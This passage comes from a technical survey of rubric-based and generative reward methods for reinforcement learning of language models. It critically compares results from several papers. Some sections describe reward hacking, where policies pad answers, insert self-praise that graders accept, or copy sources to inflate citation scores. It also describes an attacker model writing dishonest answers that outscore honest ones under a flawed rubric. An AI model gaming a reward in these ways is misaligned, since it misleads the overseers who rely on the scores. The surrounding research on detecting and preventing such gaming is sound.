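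Jiang and colleagues report a 3.0% improvement over strong baselines. They stress that the reinforcement learning needs only preference pairs, but the warm-up used rubrics from OpenRubrics and judgments from GPT-5-mini, so the method depends on a stronger model at the start. Neither phase checks whether a criterion is a good reason for preferring an answer. If annotators tended to prefer longer answers, a rubric that favours length would be rewarded in training.

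### Faults that appear during training

A developer who writes a rubric before training can only list the faults that come to mind or that the untrained policy already shows. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid gets the same full score as one that doesn't. If the policy starts padding its answers with such remarks, the reward doesn't discourage it.

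They also cite earlier work in which policies learned to include self-praise such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and the grader often accepted these claims. Few people would think to write a criterion against this in advance.

The paper offers a formal argument for adding criteria as well. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, and the rubric has some of them, with the right weights. Then the gap between the ideal policy gradient g_U (the direction of the update) and the actual one g_R is at most

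$$\|g_U-g_R\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}\;\cdot\;\|w_I\|_1$$

where the last factor is the total size of the missing weights. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers this limit. The argument doesn't cover criteria that are wrong, and a model that proposes new ones at every training step will probably propose some of those too.

### Scale AI's online elicitation

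At each training step, the method of Rezaei and colleagues does the following for every prompt:

1. The current policy writes eight answers and a control policy writes eight more. The control is either the model from before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. o3-mini compares the answers in eight pairs. It lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Its instructions require each criterion to come from something in one of the answers, and ask for criteria that separate helpful answers from ones that game the system.
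3. A further model call merges overlapping criteria, which leaves about eight.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the answers on the original rubric plus the new criteria, and GRPO updates the policy.

The list of new criteria starts empty again at the next step. The results below come from separate training runs on the everyday and expert prompts, and all figures are percentages.

| Reward in training | Held-out everyday prompts | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Held-out expert prompts | GPQA-Diamond |
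|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| Likert | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 36.7 | 34.5 |
| Human rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| Human rubrics plus a fixed general list | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 39.7 | 36.6 |
| Human rubrics plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
| Online, control from before training | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
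| Online, control from previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

The reported gain of up to 8 points over human rubrics is on AlpacaEval, where the win rate rose from 46.4% to as much as 55.0%. After adjustment for length, the gain is 2.4 or 3.5 points, depending on the control. Most of the raw gain therefore probably comes from longer answers, which is a problem for a method that should catch padding. The paper is also inconsistent about which variant produced these results. In the text, 55.0 and 31.5 belong to the same variant, but in the table they belong to different ones.

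A smaller real improvement is still likely, because both variants beat plain human rubrics in every column. Comparing answers in pairs also seems to help. Criteria from single answers did clearly worse on AlpacaEval, though about as well on the held-out everyday prompts.

### DR Tulu's evolving rubrics

DR Tulu starts training with rubrics based on a web search for each question, except that prompts taken from Rubrics as Rewards keep their existing rubrics. These initial criteria stay in use throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the question, the existing rubric, and all the current rollouts with their retrieved documents. It writes positive criteria for useful things found in some rollouts and negative criteria for bad habits, such as copying passages word for word from sources to get a better citation score.

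GPT-4.1-mini scores every rollout on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. To limit the list's length, the system removes any added criterion on which all rollouts get the same score. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps a fixed number of the highest.

Selecting criteria by how much their scores vary across rollouts suits GRPO, because a criterion that every rollout meets doesn't affect the advantages. But a large spread doesn't make a criterion important, and a vague criterion that the judge applies inconsistently will also have one. Once the policy has learned to avoid a fault, the criterion against it drops out, and the rubric writer has to notice if the fault returns.

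The finished 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks of long research answers, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning. The best earlier open agent scored 50.0. OpenAI's deep research product scored 64.9, partly on samples of 100 questions, so the two are close to tied. Evolving rubrics account for only a small part of the improvement. When Shao and colleagues trained with the initial search-based rubrics alone, the average over three of the benchmarks was at most 2 points lower, though the gap widened as training continued.

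In another run, Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, replaced both GPT models. After 1,000 steps the average was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models, so the method doesn't depend on a much stronger grader.

Shan and Shao warn that coupling rubric updates to policy updates can create feedback loops and make the criteria drift. Comparing benchmark scores with and without rubric updates doesn't rule that out, because the criteria could drift in ways the benchmarks don't measure.

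### How poor a generated rubric can be

The cheapest way to get criteria is to have the judge write them. DeepSeek-GRM, for example, judges by principles that it generates. But in *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) found that a judge's own rubrics didn't make it more accurate on average. They trained two 8-billion-parameter judges, based on Tulu 3 and Qwen3, to pick the better of two answers. Each judge then used rubrics written by its own base model. Across four benchmarks, accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.8% for the Tulu judge and rose from 74.7% to 75.6% for the Qwen judge.

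The average hides large effects in both directions. For a difficult test in which the worse answer has the more attractive style, the researchers sampled five rubrics per example and had GPT-5 rate their quality. They then compared the judges' accuracy on 300 examples that had at least one good and one bad rubric:

| Rubric | Tulu judge | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
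| High-rated | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low-rated | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Judges follow rubrics even when this leads them to make errors they would otherwise have avoided. GPT-5's ratings depended partly on whether a rubric separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so some of the difference results from how the rubrics were sorted. A developer who doesn't know which answer is better can't sort rubrics this way.

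C2, the method the paper proposes, uses known preferences to teach a rubric writer and a judge to tell helpful rubrics from misleading ones. A base model writes 16 rubrics for each preference pair, and the researchers measure how each rubric shifts the model's judgment of the pair. They keep the most helpful rubric and the most misleading one. The rubric writer learns to prefer the helpful one through direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs without a separate reward model. The judge learns through GRPO to label rubrics as helpful or misleading, and it judges without a rubric that looks misleading.

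This raised the averages to 58.3% for Tulu and 78.5% for Qwen, but used about 2.5 times as many tokens as plain judging. When nine in ten rubrics were bad, the full C2 judge based on Qwen still got 70% right, compared with 52% for the ordinary judge. Leaving the misleading examples out of training reduced accuracy more than removing any other component.

### Questions the evidence cannot settle

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) study a different failure, in which the rubric rewards a confident answer to a question that has no supportable answer. Their benchmark has 169 tasks that push for a conclusion the supplied documents can't support, and 48 answerable tasks as controls. Each impossible task comes with a certificate listing what an honest answer must acknowledge and what it may not claim.

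The rubric writer sees only the question and the documents. An attacker model (Claude Opus 5) reads the finished rubric and writes an answer intended to score as high as possible. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score this answer and a fixed honest answer. Another copy of Opus 5, the oracle, then checks the attacker's answer against the certificate. The attack succeeds if the dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one.

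One task requires a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents contain no trials on preventing infection and very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. Claude Sonnet's rubric nevertheless gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. The attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained why the documents give no such probability, scored 36.

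On 150 of the tasks, attacks succeeded against 8% of rubrics from the best of eleven writers (Opus 5) and 26% from the worst (GPT-5.4-mini). On 45 tasks chosen because at least two of three reference writers had failed on them, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Because of that selection, the higher rates don't describe ordinary use. Rubrics built from the certificates never failed on the same 45 tasks, but this result is partly circular because the oracle judges by those certificates.

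Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5.

The rates also depend heavily on the oracle. With the same 45 rubrics, attack answers and scores, the success rate was 33.3% with Opus 5 as oracle, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Qin and colleagues don't claim to know which is closest to the truth. They also didn't train a policy. Their attacker had access to the rubric, while a policy in training is usually given only the prompt and has to come across a dishonest high-scoring answer by chance, after which GRPO will reinforce it.

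### Choosing a source for the task

For questions with settled answers, as in much of medicine and science, the evidence best supports having models write the criteria from reference material. In Rubrics as Rewards, giving the rubric-writing model reference answers raised HealthBench scores by about 4 points. DR Tulu provides weaker evidence for the same approach.

For everyday open-ended prompts, the evidence is strongest for human rubrics with extra criteria from online elicitation, which improved results even after adjusting for response length. That evidence comes from one team and one 7-billion-parameter model, and judges did most of the scoring.

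Contrastive and jointly trained rubric writers suit a developer with plenty of preference data and no reference answers. They look most useful for prompts with explicit instructions, where OpenRubrics did well. However, much of the evidence for them comes from tests of how well a judge picks the better of two answers, and a policy in training can produce answers unlike any in those tests.

None of the automatic sources of criteria is reliable yet for questions the evidence can't settle. For those questions, someone probably has to write down what an answer must not claim, and check those criteria, before training starts.

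## How scores become changes to the policy

GRPO uses only one number per rollout, however good the criteria are. The update applies the resulting advantage to every token (a word or part of one) in the answer, so a good sentence in a poor answer becomes less likely along with the rest of that answer.

Suppose a rubric for the warfarin question has three criteria, and the policy writes four rollouts:

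| Rollout | Warns about bleeding (5) | Doesn't suggest stopping warfarin (3) | Says to call a doctor or pharmacist today (3) | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | 8 | +0.96 |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | 8 | +0.96 |
| C | Yes | No | No | 5 | −1.35 |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | 6 | −0.58 |

Only D includes the referral in the third criterion, telling the family to call someone today. It scores below the average of 6.75 because it omits the bleeding risk, so the GRPO update makes D less likely. A and B, which lack the referral, become more likely. Making D less likely as a whole is correct given these weights, but the update also penalizes the referral because a warning is missing elsewhere in the answer.

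A little algebra shows when this can happen. If we add up the advantages of all the rollouts that meet criterion k, the sum has the same sign as the covariance between the verdicts on that criterion and the total reward:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s_k, r) = w_k\,\mathrm{Var}(s_k) + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_k, s_j)$$

The first term is never negative, so the sum can be negative only if rollouts that meet criterion k tend to miss other criteria that carry enough weight. This easily happens by chance in a group of four, and other groups will mostly correct it. It lasts longer if the policy consistently produces this pattern, such as by giving the referral mainly in short answers that skip the explanation.

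### Groups with equal scores

If all four rollouts warn about bleeding, leave the warfarin alone and omit the referral, every total is 8 and every advantage is zero, just as when all the answers to the divisor question are right. The judge correctly identifies the omission in each rollout, but this has no effect on the policy. Equal totals can also hide differences between rollouts. If two meet the first and second criteria while the other two meet the first and third, all four again score 8.

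*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common technique called dynamic sampling, taken from DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The system samples more prompts than it needs and discards those whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, so that every remaining prompt contributes to the update. Dynamic sampling can't teach the policy a behaviour that none of its rollouts shows, and the developer still pays to generate and judge the discarded answers.

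### How often criteria lose their signal

Xia, Yang and colleagues at Zhejiang University and ByteDance studied both problems in *CriPO* (2026). They call a criterion unexplored if no rollout in the group meets it. They call it suppressed if some rollouts meet it but the advantages of those rollouts add up to less than zero. A sum of exactly zero also counts as suppressed if no more than half the group meets the criterion. The referral criterion in the table above is suppressed.

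The team counted such cases while training Qwen3-4B on the medical prompts from Rubrics as Rewards. An earlier version of the paper, *Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation* (2026), reported that over 57% of samples had suppressed criteria, with an average of 1.8 per sample, and over 83% had unexplored ones. The revised paper reports suppressed criteria in over 25% of samples, with an average of more than 1.2 among the affected samples. The definition changed slightly between versions, but the new one should count more criteria as suppressed, so it can't explain the drop. The revised figure is the one to use, and the problem is still common by that measure.

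A policy can be learning even when the count is high. In the earlier version, the average number of suppressed criteria was higher after training than before, both with plain GRPO and with the team's own method. Xia and colleagues suspect that a policy that meets more criteria also produces more answers in which other criteria outweigh one it has met.

### Correcting individual tokens

Their remedy, Criterion-Distilled Policy Optimization (CriPO), keeps GRPO and adds two corrections, one for each problem. Both use self-distillation, in which the policy serves as its own teacher after receiving extra instructions. The teacher processes the existing rollout instead of writing a new answer, and computes the probability of every possible next token at each position.

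For an unexplored criterion, CriPO takes the best rollout in the group, tells the teacher which criteria it missed and asks for a minimal revision. An additional loss then pulls the policy towards the teacher's probabilities. At position t the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$d_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_t^{\text{policy}}\big)$$

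If every rollout left out the referral, the teacher might give "Call" a high probability at a point where the best answer moved on to something else, and the loss would make the policy more likely to write "Call" there. CriPO applies the loss only to the tokens that make up 95% of the total divergence. These were 34.6% of the tokens in the first batch of medical prompts.

For a suppressed criterion, CriPO instructs the teacher to remove whatever satisfies it. Tokens to which the teacher then assigns a probability below 0.1 presumably express the behaviour. In one example, an answer about suspected placenta previa, where the placenta covers the cervix, advised against an internal examination, and the largest shift came around the word "Avoid".

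In rollout D, the method should pick out the words that tell the family to call. Their advantage would change from −0.58 to +0.1, while the rest of D would stay at −0.58. If an above-average rollout had also contained the referral, those words in D would get an advantage of zero instead, because the policy would already have a positive example.

Xia and colleagues report an average gain of 3.3 points over GRPO on Qwen3-4B, for about 7% more training time. The earlier version of the paper reported gains of 1.4 points on the same model (from 68.2 to 69.6) and 3.2 points on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B (from 59.2 to 62.4). Between the two versions, the measured problem shrank by about half, while the gain from addressing it on Qwen3-4B more than doubled. The method also changed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they evidently depend a good deal on the set-up.

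In the earlier version, Qwen3-32B judged the answers in training and GPT-4o-mini judged them in the main tests, so the evidence for the gains doesn't come only from the training judge. A further test "with a different judge" adds little because it used Qwen3-32B again. Finding the right tokens matters, since the average score fell from 68.9 to 64.9 when the researchers corrected randomly chosen tokens instead of the ones the teacher had identified.

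Correcting suppressed criteria also made the answers longer. Xia and colleagues interpret this as deeper reasoning, based on one case study. That is weak evidence, given that HealthBench, one of their tests, tends to reward longer answers anyway.

### Comparing rollouts with one another

CriPO still needs a separate score for each answer. A judge may be able to choose the better of two short stories even if it has no consistent standard for telling a 7 from an 8. Some developers therefore compute rewards from comparisons between rollouts, as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K2.

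Writing-Zero, from Alibaba, turns pairwise comparisons into advantages with a method called Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO). For each prompt, BRPO picks one rollout at random as a temporary reference. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on preferences about writing, compares each of the other rollouts with the reference, writes a critique and gives both texts a score from 0 to 10. A rollout that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1. A group of 16 needs only 15 comparisons, far fewer than comparing every rollout with every other and rewarding each for its share of wins. Because the reference always comes from the current policy, the standard rises as the policy improves.

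BRPO's signal is crude. If the reference is the best of the 16 rollouts, the second-best gets the same −1 as the worst. Jia and colleagues state that BRPO needs no normalization because the advantages average out to zero over many random references. The average is zero only if every comparison has exactly one winner. Their rule requires a rollout to win under all voting conditions, so ties and inconsistent verdicts count as losses and pull the average below zero.

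Jia and colleagues report steady improvement and more resistance to reward hacking than with a scalar reward model and GRPO. They wanted to avoid habits such as over-explanation, where the policy follows a story with a long account of how well it meets the request. But their comparison changes both the reward model and the algorithm, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) adapts BRPO to rubrics. The reward for rollout i is

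$$r_i = u_i + \gamma \sum_k v_{ik}$$

Here u_i is a preference score against the reference rollout, weighted over criteria adapted to that pair. The sum adds the results v_ik of verifiable checks, such as a word limit, and γ sets their weight. A weighted score can distinguish a clear win on important criteria from a narrow win on minor ones, whereas BRPO treats the two alike. But if the criteria differ from pair to pair, two rollouts in the same group can be rewarded by different standards.

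### Rubric Curriculum RL

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compares all the rollouts in a group and also changes the criteria during training. The team, from the University of Oxford and Microsoft Research, used a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge, without human preference data or a stronger model. The method relies on a model being better at recognizing a good story than at writing one. To test this assumption, the team had each Qwen3 model choose the best of several stories it had written. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single samples, and the advantage grew with the number of candidates and the size of the Qwen3 model.

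The paper includes a short theory of when such a judge can improve a policy. Take two rollouts and let the judge pick one. The expected gain in quality over a single rollout is

$$\mathrm{Gap} = \mu \cdot \nu$$

where μ is the average difference in quality between two rollouts and ν is how much better than chance the judge ranks them, with large differences counting for more. For a small, idealized update of size β, the policy's expected quality rises by about β/2 times this gap. Learning stops if the rollouts are all equally good (μ = 0) or the judge can only guess (ν = 0). If the judge tends to prefer the worse answer (ν < 0), training makes the policy worse. Motwani and colleagues don't claim that this guarantees improvement in real GRPO training.

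In the creative-writing experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote eight rollouts per prompt. On each criterion, a rollout's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats, so a rollout that beats five gets 5/7. Training began with one criterion, whether the story addresses the prompt, and added another every 100 steps until there were 13. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With five criteria, the newest has a weight of 1/2 and each of the others has 1/8.

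The schedule comes from a test in which the team trained policies on one criterion at a time. Each policy kept improving on its criterion, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then declined.

Giving one criterion half the weight also makes it harder to suppress. In the warfarin example, if the referral had half the weight and the other two criteria a quarter each, rollout D would have the highest total in the group. This effect weakens as more criteria are added.

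Comparing answers creates a reward signal even when a judge would rate them all the same. Motwani and colleagues count this as an advantage, which it is if the answers really differ, but if they don't, a forced choice only adds noise. The team reduced that noise by averaging over seven comparisons, and used a version of GRPO that avoids magnifying small gaps because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. BRPO instead turns each single verdict into a full +1 or −1.

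Comparing every pair on every criterion is expensive. These are the numbers of judgments per prompt if the judge considers each pair in one order only:

| Scoring method | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating per rollout | 8 | 16 |
| 13 separate verdicts per rollout | 104 | 208 |
| Comparison with one reference rollout | 7 | 15 |
| Every pair, one criterion | 28 | 120 |
| Every pair, 13 criteria | 364 | 1,560 |

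Motwani and colleagues suggest running a tournament instead of comparing every pair, so the number of comparisons would grow much more slowly with the size of the group.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained policy and one from Qwen3-4B before this training, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained policy's story 70.5% of the time. The paper relies on model judges for comparisons with other training methods. GPT-5.2 preferred the policy to one trained with the Rubrics as Rewards method in 71.4% of comparisons on FictionBench, a short-fiction benchmark.

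The team also trained policies without the comparisons or without the changing criteria. The figures are win rates against the untrained model, in percent, with GPT-5.2 as judge:

| Reward in training | FictionBench | Creative Writing Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, all criteria from the start | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Ratings, criteria added in stages | 55.7 | 61.4 |
| Comparisons, all criteria from the start | 69.6 | 68.2 |
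| Comparisons, criteria added in stages | 73.9 | 69.3 |

By this measure, most of the gain comes from the comparisons. The staged criteria make a larger difference in Elo ratings, which rank models by their head-to-head results. On Creative Writing Bench, the rating is 1577 with the criteria and 1195 without them. The paper also concludes that the order of the criteria matters little. Three random orders did well on FictionBench, with win rates from 73.9% to 81.0%, but their win rates on Creative Writing Bench ranged from 51.4% to 72.1%, and the lowest is barely better than the untrained model.

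For HealthBench, the team used 13 general medical criteria for every prompt and added another criterion every 50 steps. All reported gains are measured against the untrained Qwen3-4B. The consensus subset contains criteria that several medical professionals validated.

| Training method | Full HealthBench | Consensus subset |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics as Rewards | +8.26% | +7.53% |
| Rubrics specific to each conversation | +13.52% | +10.52% |
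| Ratings, criteria added in stages | +13.40% | +23.87% |
| Rubric Curriculum RL | +14.60% | +25.38% |

The results table lists only these differences, not the underlying scores, and it is unclear whether they are percentage points or relative gains. From a starting score of 40, a relative gain of 14.6% would be 5.8 points rather than 14.6. Either way, the lead over conversation-specific rubrics is small on the full benchmark and large on the consensus subset. The team drew the 13 criteria partly from HealthBench's own rubrics, so some of the gain over the untrained model may come from learning this benchmark's criteria.

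In medicine, unlike in fiction, most of the lead over Rubrics as Rewards comes from adding the criteria in stages. Comparisons add only 1.2 on the full benchmark and 1.5 on the consensus subset. Motwani and colleagues sensibly suggest that a judge can check fairly reliably whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, so it gains little from comparing that answer with another.

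## Generative reward models and repeated judging

A judge may score the same rollout 7 one time and 8 the next. GRPO treats this noise the same as a real difference in quality. Motwani and colleagues reduced the noise by comparing each rollout with seven others and averaging the results. A developer can also have the judge score each answer several times and combine the scores.

### Why judging again can help

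A scalar reward model computes a number from a prompt and an answer in one pass. The computation is deterministic, so repeated runs give the same number. A generative reward model (GRM) is a language model that writes a critique, from which a program extracts the reward. A GRM normally samples each token from a probability distribution, so its critiques of the same answer can differ. For example, one critique of an answer about warfarin may focus on the missing warning about bleeding, and the next on the friendly tone. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, a GRM also gives the same result on every run.

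Taking the majority of repeated verdicts amplifies a judge's existing tendency, whether that tendency is right or wrong. If a judge picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, with independent errors, the majority of nine verdicts is right 73% of the time. On a pair where the judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of nine is right only 27% of the time. With unlimited samples, the accuracy of voting equals the share of pairs on which the judge's more common verdict is correct, so voting cannot remove a bias that every sample shares.

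### The first generative reward models

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to pick the better of two answers. Before training, the model chose correctly on 52.25% of test pairs when it answered immediately and on 67.75% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

The team then trained the judge on 61,000 preference pairs in two ways. Fine-tuning it on its own reasoning, keeping only reasoning that led to the right verdict, gave 67.4%, no improvement. Direct preference optimization, which also used the reasoning behind wrong verdicts as negative examples, gave 73.9%. A scalar reward model scored about the same on these familiar prompts. Mahan and colleagues report that generative judges do better on unfamiliar prompts, with gains of 10% to 45%.

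In one of their examples, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark", and answer B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge credits B with a more comprehensive list, while the trained judge picks A because the user asked for two. The generative judges' scores come from a majority vote over 32 samples, so part of their advantage may come from the extra computation.

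The paper also shows how to turn votes into a reward. If p is the probability that the judge prefers a rollout to a fixed reference answer, the rollout's reward relative to that answer is

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the judge prefers the rollout in 24 of 32 samples, p is 0.75 and the reward is about 1.1. A single verdict wouldn't show that the preference is mild.

Lunjun Zhang and colleagues developed a related approach in *Generative Verifiers*, which treats reward modelling as next-token prediction. In such a method, the score is the probability the model assigns to a particular token, such as the one naming the better answer.

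### DeepSeek-GRM

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, set out to train a judge that would gain more from extra samples. The team, from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, published the paper in April 2025. Their main model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, starts from Google's Gemma-2-27B and judges in three steps:

1. It reads the prompt with all the candidate answers and writes principles for judging them, usually with weights.
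2. It writes a critique of each answer under those principles.
3. It gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

In one case, a student asks for an expansive review of behavioural neuroscience, with analogies or metaphors. DeepSeek-GRM wrote four principles and gave each a percentage weight: depth of the analogies (30%), coverage of the core material (30%), clarity (20%) and engagement (20%). It scored the two answers 8 and 9, matching the known preference for the second. The team's scalar model, trained on much the same data, preferred the first. DeepSeek-GRM writes the final scores itself, without a program to apply the weights, much as GPT-4o-mini did under implicit aggregation in Rubrics as Rewards.

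A preliminary test led to the idea of training a model to write principles. The team had GPT-4o write principles and scores four times for each example and kept the principles whose scores agreed with the known preference. They then compared how two judges performed with these principles, with principles each judge wrote for itself, and with none. Chat Hard consists of difficult pairs of chat answers, and IFEval tests adherence to precise instructions. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

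| Principles | GPT-4o, Chat Hard | GPT-4o, IFEval | Gemma-2-27B, Chat Hard | Gemma-2-27B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Written by the judge itself | 75.9 | 55.6 | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that principles a model writes for itself barely help, while good principles help significantly. That fits the GPT-4o results, but Gemma gained almost 5 points on Chat Hard from its own principles. The filtering that selected the good principles used the test's correct answers, and even with that advantage GPT-4o improved by only 1.7 points on Chat Hard, so better principles alone were unlikely to improve a strong judge much.

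A later test avoids the problem with the answer key. It gave GPT-4o unfiltered principles from the trained DeepSeek-GRM, which raised its scores to 78.1 on Chat Hard and 58.3 on IFEval, slightly higher than with the filtered principles. So the trained model had learned to write principles that another judge could use.

### Self-Principled Critique Tuning

The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, has two stages. The first, rejective fine-tuning, teaches the model the format by example. To produce the examples, an earlier DeepSeek model, V2.5, judged each set of answers three times. The team threw out every judgment that disagreed with the known preference. They also threw out every set that the model judged correctly all three times, because those sets were too easy.

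V2.5 failed to judge some sets of answers correctly in three attempts. For these, the team could add the correct choice to the prompt as a hint and keep the resulting critique if its scores agreed with the hint. V2.5 sometimes took shortcuts in these critiques, especially on reasoning tasks, presumably because it could match the hint without examining the answers closely. The team fine-tuned on about 186,000 judgments and more than a million ordinary instruction examples.

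In the second stage, rule-based reinforcement learning, the judge itself is the model that GRPO updates. It writes four judgments of each example, and a program assigns each judgment a reward:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } n \ge 2 \text{ and the best answer alone has the highest score} \\ +1 & \text{if } n = 1 \text{ and the score equals the correct label} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

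where n is the number of answers. If A is the best of three answers, scores of 8, 5 and 6 earn +1, while 8, 8 and 3 earn −1 because A only ties for first. The program never reads the principles or the critique. They change only because some of them lead to correct scores more often than others.

The team used a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, with no separate reward for format, because with a weak penalty the judge collapsed on parts of the benchmarks, such as harmlessness.

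The rule gives the same reward for scoring the best answer highest whether the margin is one point or seven, and it ignores the order of the other answers. This is a limitation for GRPO, which uses the scores of all 16 rollouts, including the differences among mediocre ones.

### Adding up the scores

To combine k judgments, DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores that each answer received:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

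where S_{i,j} is the score of answer i in judgment j. The answers appear in a new random order each time, to cancel any preference for a position. Suppose answer A to the warfarin question warns about bleeding and tells the family to call a pharmacist, while answer B is warm and reassuring but leaves out the warning. Four judgments might go as follows:

| Judgment | Main concern of the critique | Score of A | Score of B |
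|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain wording | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | Reassuring tone | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | Warning about bleeding | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | Whom to contact | 8 | 7 |
| Total | | 30 | 27 |

Only two of the four judgments score A higher, but A has the higher total. The total can also be any whole number from 4 to 40, so ties between rollouts become rarer. Each judgment can use different principles, so the total covers more aspects of the answers than one critique would.

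A single bad judgment can change which answer has the higher total. If the second critique had described the bleeding warning as scaremongering and scored the answers 3 and 9, B would have won by 29 to 27. The team therefore trained a meta reward model, a scalar model that estimates whether a judgment's scores put the right answer first. By default, only the half of the judgments that this model rates highest are summed. If it rated judgments 3 and 4 highest, A would win by 17 to 13 despite the bad critique.

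The meta model learned from judgments that the team had marked right or wrong, including some written by DeepSeek-GRM. It is another 27-billion-parameter network, and it outputs ratings without explanations, so the complete system again depends partly on a scalar model.

### What the extra samples gained

Liu and colleagues report percentage accuracy on four sets of known preferences. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness. PPE Preference contains choices by members of the public, and PPE Correctness contains right and wrong answers to checkable questions.

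| Judge | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, greedy decoding | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 1 sample | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| 8 samples | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 8 samples and meta model | 89.8 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
| 32 samples | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
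| 32 samples and meta model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| Scalar model, same base | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (scalar) | 92.0 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |

The paper reports that using 32 randomly sampled judgments instead of one raises the score from 67.9 to 71.0, a gain of 3.1 points. But a single judgment with greedy decoding, which takes no more computation than one random sample, already scores 69.9. About two-thirds of the reported gain therefore only recovers what random sampling had lost, and 32 times the computation adds 1.1 points over greedy decoding. Most of those 1.1 points come from the first eight samples.

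The meta model adds more than voting does. With 32 samples, it raises the average to 72.8, ahead of GPT-4o, while voting alone falls slightly short of GPT-4o. Using only the judgment the meta model rates highest gives 71.5, slightly better than adding up all 32 votes. Recognizing bad critiques seems to help at least as much as collecting more critiques.

Reinforcement learning made voting more useful. Before it, going from one sample to eight raised the average from 67.8 to 69.3; afterwards, the same change raised it from 67.9 to 70.6. Another design, which writes a critique and then computes a scalar score from it, gained only 0.3 points from eight samples. Its scores hardly varied across samples, even though its critiques varied a good deal.

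Liu and colleagues also argue that sampling a small judge more often can improve results as much as using a much larger one. On RewardBench, DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 88.5 with 32 samples, and a version with 671 billion parameters scored 88.4 with greedy decoding. But because of limited resources, the larger model was trained without reinforcement learning and with much less fine-tuning data. It is also a mixture of experts, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so one judgment from it may well take less compute than 32 from the small model.

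### Where DeepSeek-GRM stays weak

On PPE Correctness, the scalar model with the same base beats DeepSeek-GRM by 6.9 points under greedy decoding, and 32 votes hardly help. DeepSeek-GRM's weakness is clearest in code. Each question comes with two answers, so guessing would score 50%. DeepSeek-GRM scored 50.1% with greedy decoding, 49.9% with 32 samples and 50.8% with the meta model, so repeated judging barely improved its ability to tell whether a program works. The scalar model scored 68.8%.

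The meta model raised the PPE Correctness score by 2.8 points at 32 samples. About two-thirds of that gain came from IFEval, where accuracy rose from 61.0% to 70.4%, and very little came from mathematics, science or code.

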